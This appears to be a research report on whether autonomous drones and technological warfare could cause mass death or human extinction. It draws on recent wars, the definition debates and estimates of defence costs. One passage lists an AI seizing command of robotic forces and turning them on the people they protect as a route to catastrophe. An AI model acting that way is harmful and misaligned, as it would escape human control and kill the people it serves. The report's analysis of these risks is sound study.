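# Autonomous Drones and Technological Warfare as Threats to Human Survival

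## What are autonomous weapons, and what would count as mass harm or extinction?

Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. They include ground vehicles, vessels and systems fixed to ships' decks, but most public debate concerns drones, which are aircraft with no crew on board. Armed forces have long used machines with part of this ability. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, writing for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, trace "fire and forget" weapons to the acoustic torpedoes of the Second World War, which homed on a ship's noise after launch. Since then the hardware has become far cheaper, and software can now recognise a vehicle or a person in a camera image.

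Autonomous weapons are one part of technological warfare, which means warfare by autonomous machines, or against the technical systems on which a society or its armed forces depend. The term covers a drone that hunts soldiers, as well as a missile or computer virus that disables a power grid. Researchers who study global catastrophes have begun to ask whether such warfare could kill vast numbers of people, bring down civilisation or even cause human extinction. The answer depends on how one distinguishes an autonomous weapon from an ordinary one, and a terrible war from a threat to humanity.

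### Degrees of autonomy

The usual definitions depend on what a weapon does, not on how it looks or how intelligent it is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage (attack) targets by itself. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same wording in Directive 3000.09. The weapon must both select and engage the target, so a guided missile that steers itself into a ship does not qualify if a person chose the ship.

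An autonomous weapon's sensors register heat, light, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares these signals with what the ICRC calls a generalised target profile, a description of the kind of thing to attack. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who switched it on may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews points out. This process does not require artificial intelligence, though AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise and can make its behaviour harder to predict.

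Drones differ in how much of the work a person hands over to the machine. Remote-controlled drones leave the most to the person. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper sit in a ground station, watch a video feed, choose the target and fire. The small quadcopters that pilots steer into vehicles using video goggles are also remote-controlled. All these drones need a working radio link, which an enemy can jam. This is a large part of the appeal of autonomy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) identifies the ability to operate where communications are poor or absent as the expected benefit of autonomous weapons.

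Semi-autonomous drones are in the middle. A person selects the target, and software handles other functions such as the final approach, so the attack can continue if the link to the operator fails. *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, gives the Ukrainian Saker and the Russian Lancet as examples and describes the practice as already widespread. However, it says the operator chooses "the area or the general target", which is looser than the definition. If the operator marks only an area and the software finds something to attack inside it, the operator has not selected a target, and the drone is autonomous in that mode, whatever its maker calls it. A change of settings may therefore turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one.

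Israel's Harpy, on the market since the 1990s, is a fully autonomous drone. It circles over an area, detects radar transmissions and dives on their source without an operator approving that particular target. Several weapons that are not drones work on the same principle. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) cites a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in its zone, and the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, which both shoot down incoming projectiles.

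Military writers often describe this scale by whether a person is "in the loop" of decisions, "on the loop" (watching, with the power to halt an attack) or "out of the loop". *Warfare* equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous, whereas the US directive classes a supervised weapon as autonomous because the machine still selects the target. The directive's usage seems better. A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but *Warfare* itself notes that a human's ability to monitor and react is poor compared with the machine's speed, and the off switch makes little difference if nobody can reach it in time.

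The number of autonomous weapons also depends on the definition. According to Vesti.bg, the monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch reported that no weapon in routine use by August 2026 acted fully autonomously from detection to strike. But Maas and colleagues note that dozens of countries have protected their warships with fully autonomous guns for years. Both statements can be true only if the monitoring group excludes such defensive guns or doesn't consider them fully autonomous when a person supervises them.

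### Why governments have no agreed definition

In September 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed on a working description of a lethal autonomous weapon. They described it as a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding, and it is not yet clear whether a treaty will follow.

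Autonomous weapons are hard to define partly because the wording is ambiguous or disputed. "Identify" can mean recognising an object that fits a target profile, which any autonomous weapon does. It can also mean creating the profile, but very few weapons could do that, so this reading would exclude almost all of them. States have also argued over "lethal" for a decade. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) recounts that China, Russia, the United States and others insisted on the word, while Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and others replied that the laws of war do not distinguish lethal weapons from others, and that a weapon that destroys buildings or maims people raises the same problems.

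It is harder to settle how specific a human choice has to be. The agreed text excludes weapons whose operators have themselves chosen a specific target or group of targets. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a particular formation the attackers had identified would count as such a group, but a class of targets from which the machine chooses would not. In the sessions that the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records, Ireland objected that even a specific choice becomes outdated, because the operator's assessment of what is in front of the weapon grows less reliable the longer and farther it flies. This seems right, and it means there is no clear boundary between a slow semi-autonomous weapon and an autonomous one.

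A definition must also settle which components count as part of a weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could cover distant sensors and analytical software merely because they can feed data to a weapon. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, judged that an earlier draft excluded software that only recommends targets to a human officer.

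States have an interest in how autonomous weapons are defined, because the definition will determine which arsenals any later rules could cover. Varella, who writes for a disarmament group and favours a ban, suspects some of the heavily armed states of prolonging the argument on purpose, though this is a guess about their motives. Several delegations in the same debate made the more useful point that a broad definition does not ban anything by itself.

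### Swarms, mass launches and weapons of mass destruction

A drone swarm consists of many drones that share information and coordinate their actions. If one fails, the others adjust. In a mass launch, each drone follows its own instructions without responding to the others. Hundreds of drones that take off on the same night and fly preset routes are a mass launch. Most drone light shows are too, because a computer plans every path beforehand and the drones do not coordinate with each other.

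Swarming and autonomy are separate properties. The drones in a swarm might coordinate their own flight while a person chooses every target, and a single Harpy is autonomous even when operating alone. The distinction matters for estimates of harm because a swarm might let a few people direct a great many weapons, whereas a mass launch needs planning and crews roughly in proportion to its size. In both cases, the drones still have to be built.

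Some people call armed swarms weapons of mass destruction. The oldest official definition, from a United Nations commission in 1948, lists atomic, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. A swarm would meet that definition only if it could kill on a similar scale. American criminal law defines the term much more loosely and includes ordinary bombs, which makes the label nearly useless for judging whether a weapon threatens human survival. Even meeting the 1948 definition would not show that swarms could cause a global catastrophe. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed between 70,000 and 140,000 people, which is far fewer than rifles and hunger have killed and far below any threshold that researchers use for a global catastrophe.

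### The ladder of harm

This report uses separate terms for four levels of outcome. Mass harm is death or severe suffering on a large scale, whether or not it leads to any of the other three. A global catastrophe kills at least one million people across several world regions within a few years. Civilisational collapse is the lasting loss of the institutions, industry and trade that support most of the population. Extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot recover.

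The figure of one million comes from Maas and colleagues, who admit that any threshold is contestable. They needed one because military AI, unlike an asteroid, produces borderline cases, with deaths in the hundreds of thousands or low millions. They quote an influential earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that is stricter about deaths. Under that definition, 10 million deaths or an economic loss of 10 trillion dollars would count, but 10,000 deaths might not.

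The two definitions differ in more than their death thresholds. Maas and colleagues require deaths in several regions, so the Korean War, which killed more than two million people on one peninsula, was not a global catastrophe by their definition. Bostrom and Ćirković allow some region to escape unscathed, and their economic test could include an attack on power grids or ports that killed relatively few people directly. One million deaths would be 0.012% of the present world population of about 8.3 billion, and ten million would be 0.12%, so a war could pass either threshold and leave almost everyone alive.

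Each step up in severity therefore needs its own argument. Mass harm would become a global catastrophe only if the killing spread between regions and the means of killing lasted long enough. Collapse is a further claim, because institutions can survive huge numbers of deaths or soon recover from them. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of humanity, yet West Germany and Japan, both in ruins in 1945, were industrial powers again within two decades. Collapse can also come before most of the deaths, if the systems that supply food and water fail first. Even collapse would not necessarily mean extinction, since humans lived without industry for nearly all of their history.

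The point has a simple mathematical form. Anything that causes extinction also passes the lower levels, so

P(extinction) = P(mass harm) × P(catastrophe, given mass harm) × P(collapse, given catastrophe) × P(extinction, given collapse).

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last three terms is one in ten. Then one in a thousand episodes of mass harm would end in extinction. The real values are unknown and surely differ between kinds of war, but an argument that establishes only the first term still leaves the other three to be established.

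### Why extinction is the hardest outcome to reach

There are so many people that killing 99.99% of them would still leave more than 800,000, about the population of San Francisco. People also live almost everywhere, so some of the survivors would be in places where no one has had reason to fight a war, such as high valleys, small Pacific islands, Antarctic stations, and ships at sea.

Conservation biologists have long used a rule of thumb that an isolated population needs about 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and about 500 to keep its genetic variety in the long run. Not everyone has children, so 500 breeding members imply a community of perhaps a few thousand. The rule is crude and some biologists want higher numbers, but 800,000 survivors would leave a wide margin. Humanity would fall to 5,000 people only if about six in every ten million survived.

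This does not make extinction impossible. Spread evenly over the world's habitable land, 800,000 people would come to about one per 125 square kilometres, too few to form communities, so much would depend on whether survivors lived in clusters and could find one another. Even with enough genetic diversity, they would need food, seed and some practical skill. Most importantly, the calculation applies only if the killing stops. Survivors of a single blow, however large, would have time to recover, but they might not if the cause persisted for years or deliberately searched for people. Dispersal protects people much less against a deliberate search than against an accident.

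Technological warfare could lead to these outcomes in four ways. Autonomous machines could kill people directly, and the death toll would depend on how many machines an attacker could build and keep in action. Attacks could destroy critical infrastructure (the power, water, fuel, food, health, transport and communication systems that a population needs to live), leaving people to die of thirst, hunger and disease. A conflict involving autonomous weapons, or an attack on military technology, could escalate to nuclear war. Finally, a ruler, an intruder or an AI could gain command of robotic forces and turn them on the people they were supposed to protect.

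## What have drones done in recent wars, and how well do defences stop them?

People fighting in Ukraine estimate that drones cause most of the casualties among soldiers there. Drones also caused most of the civilian deaths that the United Nations confirmed in Sudan in 2026. Iran launched more than a thousand drones at a single Gulf state early in its 2026 war with the United States. In nearly all of these attacks, a person chose the target or fixed the destination before launch. The three wars therefore provide much more evidence about cheap drones used in large numbers than about machines that select their own targets.

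### Drones in Ukraine, the Gulf and Sudan

Most drones in Ukraine are small quadcopters that a pilot flies into a soldier or vehicle some kilometres away. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* recounts that Ukraine began by buying off-the-shelf machines of the kind film-makers use, at a few hundred dollars apiece. An American Predator or Reaper costs tens of millions. Ukraine and Russia then each built a drone industry. Ukrainian officials say their country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and that its factories could make four million a year. Vladimir Putin gave a figure of about 1.5 million for Russia in 2024. Outsiders cannot audit these numbers, both governments have reason to exaggerate, and production has grown since. Many of the drones also crash or lose their signal before they reach a target.

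Long-range attack drones are larger and more expensive. Iran's Shahed-136 flies hundreds of kilometres to a location set before launch and explodes there, and Russia builds its own version, the Geran. Most published estimates of the unit cost are between $20,000 and $50,000. On one night in June 2026, Russia launched 656 long-range drones and 73 missiles at Ukrainian cities, according to Ukrainian Air Force figures in Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026). Ukraine attacks on a similar scale. In August it launched almost 800 drones at Russian targets two days after a comparable salvo, according to editor Nick Turse's introduction to Gordon's *It’s Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). Such attacks are better described as mass launches than as swarms, Turse's term, because he does not indicate that the drones coordinate with one another.

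Estimates of the share of military casualties caused by drones in the Russia-Ukraine war range from 70% to 90%, but they don't all measure the same thing. Roman Kostenko, secretary of the defence committee of Ukraine's parliament, told the *New York Times* in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of all Russian and Ukrainian casualties. Commanders told the newspaper that the figure reached 80% in some battles. Claims of up to 90% generally come from the Ukrainian side and concern only Russian losses. All of these estimates come from one side in the war. They may also be too high, because drones, unlike artillery shells, film their hits.

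Drones account for a much lower share of the civilian deaths counted by the United Nations. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) reports 2,514 confirmed civilian deaths in Ukraine in 2025. Short-range drones killed 577 of these people, or 23%, up from 226 the year before. UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) gives 395 such deaths from February 2022 to April 2025. Long-range weapons killed another 682 people in 2025, but the monitors count missiles and drones together in that category, so drones of all kinds caused between 23% and 50% of the civilian deaths that year.

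Civilian deaths rose again in 2026. Interfax-Ukraine's *UN* (2026) reports that the monitors confirmed 2,957 from January to October, more than in all of 2025. Short-range drones killed 89 people in June, their highest monthly toll of the war up to then, according to *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), an update from the UN human rights office. In October they killed 68 of the 372 civilians who died, while long-range missiles and drones killed 177, according to the Bulgarian article *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026). Glide bombs, an older kind of weapon that aircraft drop from a distance, killed 92 that month, more than short-range drones did. Confirmed deaths since February 2022 total 17,994, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026), but the real number is probably much higher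 because monitors cannot reach many places.

Short-range drones do harm that death counts don't measure. *‘Hunted’ by drones* (UN News, 2026) reports that people who fled villages near the front told UN monitors they felt hunted while shopping, cycling or walking a dog. Danielle Bell, the head of the UN mission, has described many areas near the front as effectively uninhabitable, since in some communities even an ambulance cannot come safely. Human pilots fly nearly all of the drones responsible. Russia reported 250 civilian deaths on its own territory in the first half of 2026, but UN monitors cannot check that figure because they have no access to the country.

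In the Gulf, Iran relied on long-range drones and missiles. By 6 March 2026, the United Arab Emirates had counted 1,184 Iranian drones, 205 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles, according to Kurdistan24's *UAE Says Iran Has Launched 205 Missiles and 1,184 Drones*. The attacks had killed three people and lightly injured 112. In June, the Gulf Cooperation Council, the regional bloc, claimed that its members had intercepted more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). Fighting was still breaking out at the end of August, when the Emirates intercepted another Iranian drone over their waters, according to Naharnet's *UAE says it intercepted Iranian drone over its territorial waters* (2026).

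Sudan had far fewer drones than the Gulf but far more deaths from them. Between January and October 2026, the UN human rights office confirmed more than 2,230 civilian deaths in the civil war between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, including over 1,630 (73%) caused by drones. allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026), which carries the UN press release, lists at least 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 on health facilities in the first half of the year, as well as attacks on fuel and, later, on power stations. The pace of killing then rose, with at least 306 deaths from drone strikes in the first three weeks of October, according to an earlier allAfrica report. Sudan's towns have far weaker air defences than Kyiv or Dubai, which probably explains much of the difference from the Gulf.

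### How much of this is autonomous

Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, writes in Salon that no reliable count exists of drones with autonomous functions. Reports of their use suggest to her that they are a small percentage of the millions of drones Russia and Ukraine have deployed. Most of these are semi-autonomous. In November 2025, for instance, a Ukrainian pilot selected a target, probably a Russian tank, and then lost contact with the drone, whose software completed the attack. Claims that a machine has chosen its own target rest mainly on four cases.

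The oldest case is from Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces of the Tripoli government had used armed drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2 quadcopter, to pursue Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops in 2020. The panel wrote that these weapons had been programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator, in which case software would choose which vehicle or person to strike. It did not identify an attack in which this happened. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the Kargu-2 cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. As the Ukrainian news site Glavcom points out, nobody has confirmed a death.

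The test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, became public in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters to a stretch of the front to destroy whatever their software recognised there. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to full autonomy and chose every target themselves, with no video feed and no way for anyone to intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Operators inspected the ground afterwards with piloted drones and found a couple of dead soldiers and a destroyed truck.

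This would be a clear case of autonomous killing if it happened as described, but the evidence is thin. No recording of the attack exists. An inspection can show that soldiers are dead, but not what selected them as targets or, in the middle of a battle, even which weapon killed them. Kokhanovskyy was not there, according to the Ukrainian site Glavnoe. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he also has a commercial interest, since he is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomy. The date is also uncertain. "Two years ago" would mean 2024, but Glavcom places the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and the best-known one around Bakhmut was in 2023. McAuliffe raises a more basic doubt because some reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, in which case they may not have selected any targets.

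There is physical evidence about the Russian V2U, though not of a killing. Russia reportedly introduced this drone in early 2025. In the wreckage, Ukrainian analysts found a small commercial Nvidia computer suited to running image-recognition software, and versions recovered late that year had no equipment for communicating with an operator. McAuliffe concludes that the V2U can find and attack a target unaided. However, Ukrainian intelligence also thinks the drone navigates by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, and that alone would require a computer and a camera. The hardware therefore shows what the drone could do, but the software or a record of an actual attack would be needed to show that it had done so.

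On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence from a *New York Times* investigation. About six drones flew together, none of them transmitting radio signals. Wreckage from the attacks had cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for an operator's signal. One computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said its code showed which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack. Operators had apparently sent the drone to that filling station and left the software to find a propane tank there.

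Nvidia examined the newspaper's photographs and confirmed that the computer was its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But those photographs show two other drones that failed to explode, and the *Times* did not publish photographs of the wreckage of the one that killed three people. The experts who interpreted the code are Ukrainian, and so belong to one side of the war. A missing antenna would not prove anything by itself, because the drone might be following a programmed route, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said that this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed, a condition that Rzeczpospolita includes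 and The Insider omits.

Whether the strike was autonomous depends on what counts as the target. A person selected the filling station. If that was the target, the drone was semi-autonomous and the software only refined its aim, which fits McAuliffe's description of the attack as a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. But the chair of the Geneva talks considered a class of objects too general to count as a target. On that reading the strike was autonomous within narrow limits, which seems the better description. Neither the operator nor the software selected the three people who died. The drone failed to get round a building and blew up near them. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, uses the case to argue that existing law cannot assign blame when operators choose a category rather than a victim.

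If all these claims are correct, the four cases account for about five known deaths. There could well be others, since an autonomous drone sends back no video and its owner may prefer to say nothing. Both armies are still testing autonomous drones. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in July that a drone that picks its own targets had struck Russian-occupied Crimea, and that Ukraine had not mass-produced it. Turse mentions a reported Ukrainian plan to send around 1,000 autonomous drones a night against Moscow's airports, but Ukraine has not carried it out. There are too few known cases of autonomous killing to estimate how deadly such weapons would be in large numbers.

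### How jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

Both armies jam radio signals near the front. A jammer transmits on the same frequencies as a pilot's radio link or a navigation satellite, so the drone can't pick out the real signal. Each time jamming works, the other side has a reason to give the drone's own computer some task that depended on the radio link.

Navigation is the easiest task to hand to software. The software can compare camera images with stored ones and recognise landmarks such as crossroads, so the drone holds its course without satellites. The final approach comes next, because a drone near the ground often loses contact with its operator just before impact. Semi-autonomous drones already fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has also put Nvidia computers into its Geran drones. United24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet,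 says the drones probably use them to recognise targets when satellite signals fail. McAuliffe writes that the Geran system takes over only after a person has chosen the target.

Neither of these changes takes the choice of target away from people, so jamming alone can only partly explain a move to full autonomy. A drone that flies to a bridge or a factory needs no link, because someone can choose the target from a map the day before. Vehicles and soldiers move, so if the link fails before the pilot has found one, the drone must either abandon the attack or choose a target itself. The pressure to let software choose is therefore strongest when the targets are people. McAuliffe adds that autonomous drones could reduce the number of operators an army needs, which would remain a motive for autonomy even without jamming.

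Glavcom reports that Ukraine's defence ministry requires a person to confirm the target, although officials are discussing with manufacturers whether to loosen the rule. In the same article, the British researcher Anthony King argues that, ethics aside, human control is still more effective at this stage of the war. The Bakhmut test gives his argument some support. Kokhanovskyy says the army never repeated the test on a larger scale, though he blames the rules rather than the results.

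### The defences and how often they work

Jamming is the cheapest defence against drones because one transmitter can affect many of them and uses no ammunition. However, it also interferes with friendly drones and civilian navigation. It is much less effective against drones that need no signal, so it becomes less useful as drones become more autonomous.

Guns and missiles destroy the drone itself. Guns are cheap to fire but reach only a few kilometres, so a country needs many of them to cover its territory. Missiles protect a much wider area but cost far more. Interceptor drones, a newer option, are small, fast aircraft that collide with an attacker or explode beside it. They cost a few thousand dollars or less, but they need radar or other sensors to find the target, and usually a trained pilot. In Kokhanovskyy's planned battery, a person would take part only in the last step, so defence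 is moving towards autonomy as well. Letting an interceptor choose among uncrewed drones doesn't raise the same moral problem as letting a weapon choose among soldiers.

Directed-energy weapons burn a drone with a laser or disable its electronics with a burst of microwaves. Each shot costs very little, but the equipment is expensive and few armies have much of it. A laser must hold its beam on one target at a time and works poorly in fog or cloud. Nets are the simplest defence. Ukraine hangs them over roads and positions near the front, where they can catch a quadcopter, but they offer little protection from a Shahed, which weighs about 200 kilograms.

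Governments publish overall results and rarely break them down by type of defence. The following figures come from the Emirati defence ministry and the Ukrainian Air Force, as reported by Kurdistan24 and Interfax-Ukraine.

| Attack | Launched | Got through | Stopped or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones at the UAE, up to 6 March 2026 | 1,184 | 74 | 93.8% |
| Drones at the UAE, 6 March alone | 112 | 3 | 97.3% |
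| Ballistic missiles at the UAE, up to 6 March | 205 | 2 | 99.0% (including 13 that fell in the sea) |
| Drones at Ukraine, one night in June 2026 | 656 | 33 | 95.0% |
| Missiles at Ukraine, the same night | 73 | 33 | 54.8% |

The two countries count differently. The Emirati ministry reports drones that fell inside the country, whether or not they hit anything of value. The Ukrainian Air Force reports strikes on targets, so the remaining 95% includes drones that were sent astray by jamming or got lost. Defenders also have an interest in reporting high success rates, and neither set of figures has been independently checked. Still, two quite different air defences stopped or avoided more than nine in ten long-range drones, and reporting alone is unlikely to explain that. These drones are slow and fly for hours, which gives defenders time to respond.

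In Ukraine, missiles were much harder to stop than drones. On that June night, 73 missiles produced as many hits as 656 drones. At least 22 civilians died, but the published figures do not show whether missiles or drones killed them. The Emirates did far better against ballistic missiles, perhaps because they had more interceptors per incoming missile. However, Turse writes that Iran's drones and missiles later defeated American countermeasures in the Middle East and greatly increased American casualties. Average interception rates over a night or a week can hide a single failure that matters more than all the successes.

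### The price of stopping a drone

Suppose an attacking drone costs *D*, an interceptor costs *c*, and each interceptor has a probability *p* of hitting. A defender who keeps firing until something hits will use 1/*p* interceptors on average, so

cost of stopping one drone = *c* / *p*.

The defender spends less than the attacker only if *c* is smaller than *p* × *D*.

A Shahed costs about $35,000 and an American Patriot missile about $4 million, so even if every missile hits, shooting down a drone costs about 114 times as much as the drone itself. At that price, the 1,184 drones that Iran had launched at the Emirates by 6 March would have cost about $41 million. Using one Patriot for each of the 1,110 that the Emirates intercepted would have cost $4.4 billion and used up nearly two years of production, since the manufacturer delivered only about 600 of the newest type in 2025. The Emirates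 almost certainly did not use a Patriot against every drone. They also have cheaper weapons, and their spokesman said early in the war that their ammunition would last for an extended period.

Interceptor drones turn the defender's cost disadvantage of more than a hundredfold into an advantage. At $2,500 per interceptor and a 50% hit rate, stopping a Shahed costs an average of $5,000, a seventh of what the attacker paid for it. The defender would still spend less than the attacker if only one interceptor in ten hit, and would break even at about one in 14. Stopping all 1,110 drones at the 50% rate would cost $5.6 million. These figures exclude radars, crews, training and the interceptors kept ready in places that no drone attacks.

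That advantage does not extend to the smallest drones. An interceptor that hits half the time would have to cost less than $250 for each kill to cost less than a $500 quadcopter. This is why armies near the front still depend heavily on jamming, nets and ordinary guns.

Price ratios can also mislead because they leave out the value of what the defender protects. A $4 million missile is worth its price if it saves a power station or a block of flats full of people. For days or weeks, a rich country can afford to spend more on interceptors than its attacker spends on drones. Over months, the harder limit is how fast factories can replace the interceptors fired, and cheap interceptors help with that at least as much as they help the budget.

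### What carries over to the defence of cities

The interception rates for long-range drones apply fairly directly to cities, since cities were among the places attacked. The record of quadcopters applies much less, because they dominate a front where the two armies are within a few kilometres of each other, and those launched from enemy territory cannot reach a city far behind the lines. The nets and small jammers that protect a road would be hard to extend across several hundred square kilometres of streets, and heavy jamming would disrupt the phones and navigation that residents and ambulances use.

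Intercepted drones and missiles can still harm people on the ground. According to Fakti.bg's *UAE registers 186 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles fired at country*, an Emirati spokesman said that falling debris, not direct hits, had caused most of the damage and injuries. In Kyiv on 1 December 2026, a drone, or the remains of one, came down in front of a residential tower, and residents saw bodies near the building. Defenders can shoot a drone down anywhere over open country, but it is much better to stop one heading for a city before it arrives, which means placing sensors and interceptors well outside the city.

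A defence that stops 95% of drones still lets through 33 out of 656 and 500 out of 10,000, and there is no reason to expect that rate to hold as attacks grow, because interceptors and crews are limited. The length of an attack also matters, because shelters protect people for a night but a city cannot stay in them for weeks. For three days running in early December 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv in the daytime, when people were at work or in the shops. Drones, missiles and bombs killed at least 33 people in Kyiv, Kharkiv and Zaporizhzhia in that time.

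The biggest difference is between cities with such defences and cities without them. Iran had launched nearly 1,400 drones and missiles at the Emirates by 6 March, and three people died. In Sudan, which has no comparable defences, drones killed more than 500 civilians from July to October. The rates from Ukraine and the Gulf come from two of the best-defended airspaces in the world, and most of the world's large cities have never had to build similar defences.

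## Could drone swarms alone kill enough people to threaten humanity?

Drones have already killed thousands of civilians, nearly always with a person choosing the target or destination. Some researchers fear that autonomous drones could kill millions, because an attacker would not need a pilot for each one and could expand an attack by buying more. Their critics doubt that anyone could build, deliver and use enough of them. Since the debate began, production has grown so much that one country says it can make more drones in a year than would be needed to kill a million people, by the most quoted estimate. Killing everyone would take tens of billions of drones and some way of reaching people almost everywhere.

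### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangerous technologies, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, released a short film called *Slaughterbots*. In the film, an executive shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises and kills a particular person, and boasts that $25 million worth could kill half a city. Unknown attackers later use such drones to murder politicians and students. Russell showed the film at the United Nations talks in Geneva that month. He wanted to show that autonomous weapons automatically become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

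Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), replied within weeks. In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017), he called the film good propaganda and "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed, but objected that the story depends on four assumptions: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can organise large coordinated attacks (quoted in Mind Matters, 2018). He thought these ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful".

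Only the terrorist attacks in the film need all four assumptions. A government that used its own drones against a city would not need anyone to steal them, so in that case Scharre's argument rests only on production and defence. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), he listed jamming, microwaves, nets, other drones and ordinary bullets as defences. He added that people have more reason to invest in stopping the threat as it grows.

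Russell, the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, and Ariel Conn answered Scharre in January 2018 with *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*. They argued that a small number of people could launch essentially unlimited numbers of autonomous weapons because the weapons need no individual supervision, and called this "an inescapable logical consequence of autonomy". They also pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production.

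Their logic shows that a shortage of operators would no longer limit an attack, but the need to make the drones and get them to their victims could still limit it. Russell told Breaking Defense in 2019 that a working prototype was already possible and that the remaining barrier was mass production, which he hoped a treaty would prevent. A writer for Lawfare thought simple estimates showed that the weapons would not be difficult to mass-produce.

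Events since then have supported parts of both arguments. Governments have produced small lethal drones by the million, which Scharre doubted they would do, although they use them mainly against armies. New defences have appeared quickly, as he expected.

### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst of unconventional weapons, examined Russell's claim in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), written for a US Air Force research centre. He distinguished weapons of mass destruction from ordinary weapons by how much harm they do, whether they can spare civilians, and how they kill. Swarms kill by ordinary means, such as explosives. But he argued that a large enough swarm can pass any threshold of harm, and that software could not yet reliably tell soldiers from civilians. A man with a rifle may be a farmer, for instance, and a soldier may be too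 badly wounded to be a lawful target. Kallenborn concluded that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction and that swarms under human control are not.

The argument about size works only if swarms are much easier to enlarge than other weapons, because enough rifles or bombs would also pass any threshold. As evidence that they are, Kallenborn's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point cites Intel, which flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But these were display drones, and most light shows are mass launches rather than swarms. The largest military swarm in his study had 103 unarmed drones. Russell also said in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) that he knew of no demonstration in which 10,000 drones had worked together as a unit.

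Autonomous drones could kill a great many people without communicating as a swarm, though they would waste effort when several went after the same person. Kallenborn pointed out on the podcast that communication also carries a risk, because if one drone makes a mistake and shares it, 10,000 drones may make the same mistake.

Supporters of the label "weapons of mass destruction" disagree on what justifies it. The Future of Life Institute's question-and-answer page, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concedes that these weapons would not be indiscriminate in the way nuclear or chemical weapons are. The institute uses the term because a few people could kill a very large number at low cost, and it suggests "scalable weapons of mass killing" as an alternative. Kallenborn's concern about civilians matters for the laws of war, but the institute's reason is more relevant to human survival because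 it concerns how many people could die. Kallenborn accepts that swarms are less lethal than traditional weapons of mass destruction. Maas and colleagues quote his judgement that swarms could match the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki but not most modern nuclear weapons.

### One drone for every person

The first detailed attempt to calculate what extinction by drone would take came from Alexey Turchin, a researcher on global catastrophes, in 2018. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, started with a deliberately crude model. He rounded the world's population up to 10 billion, assumed that each drone destroys itself and kills one person, and took the price of a cheap camera drone from an online shop:

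10 billion people × $30 = $300 billion.

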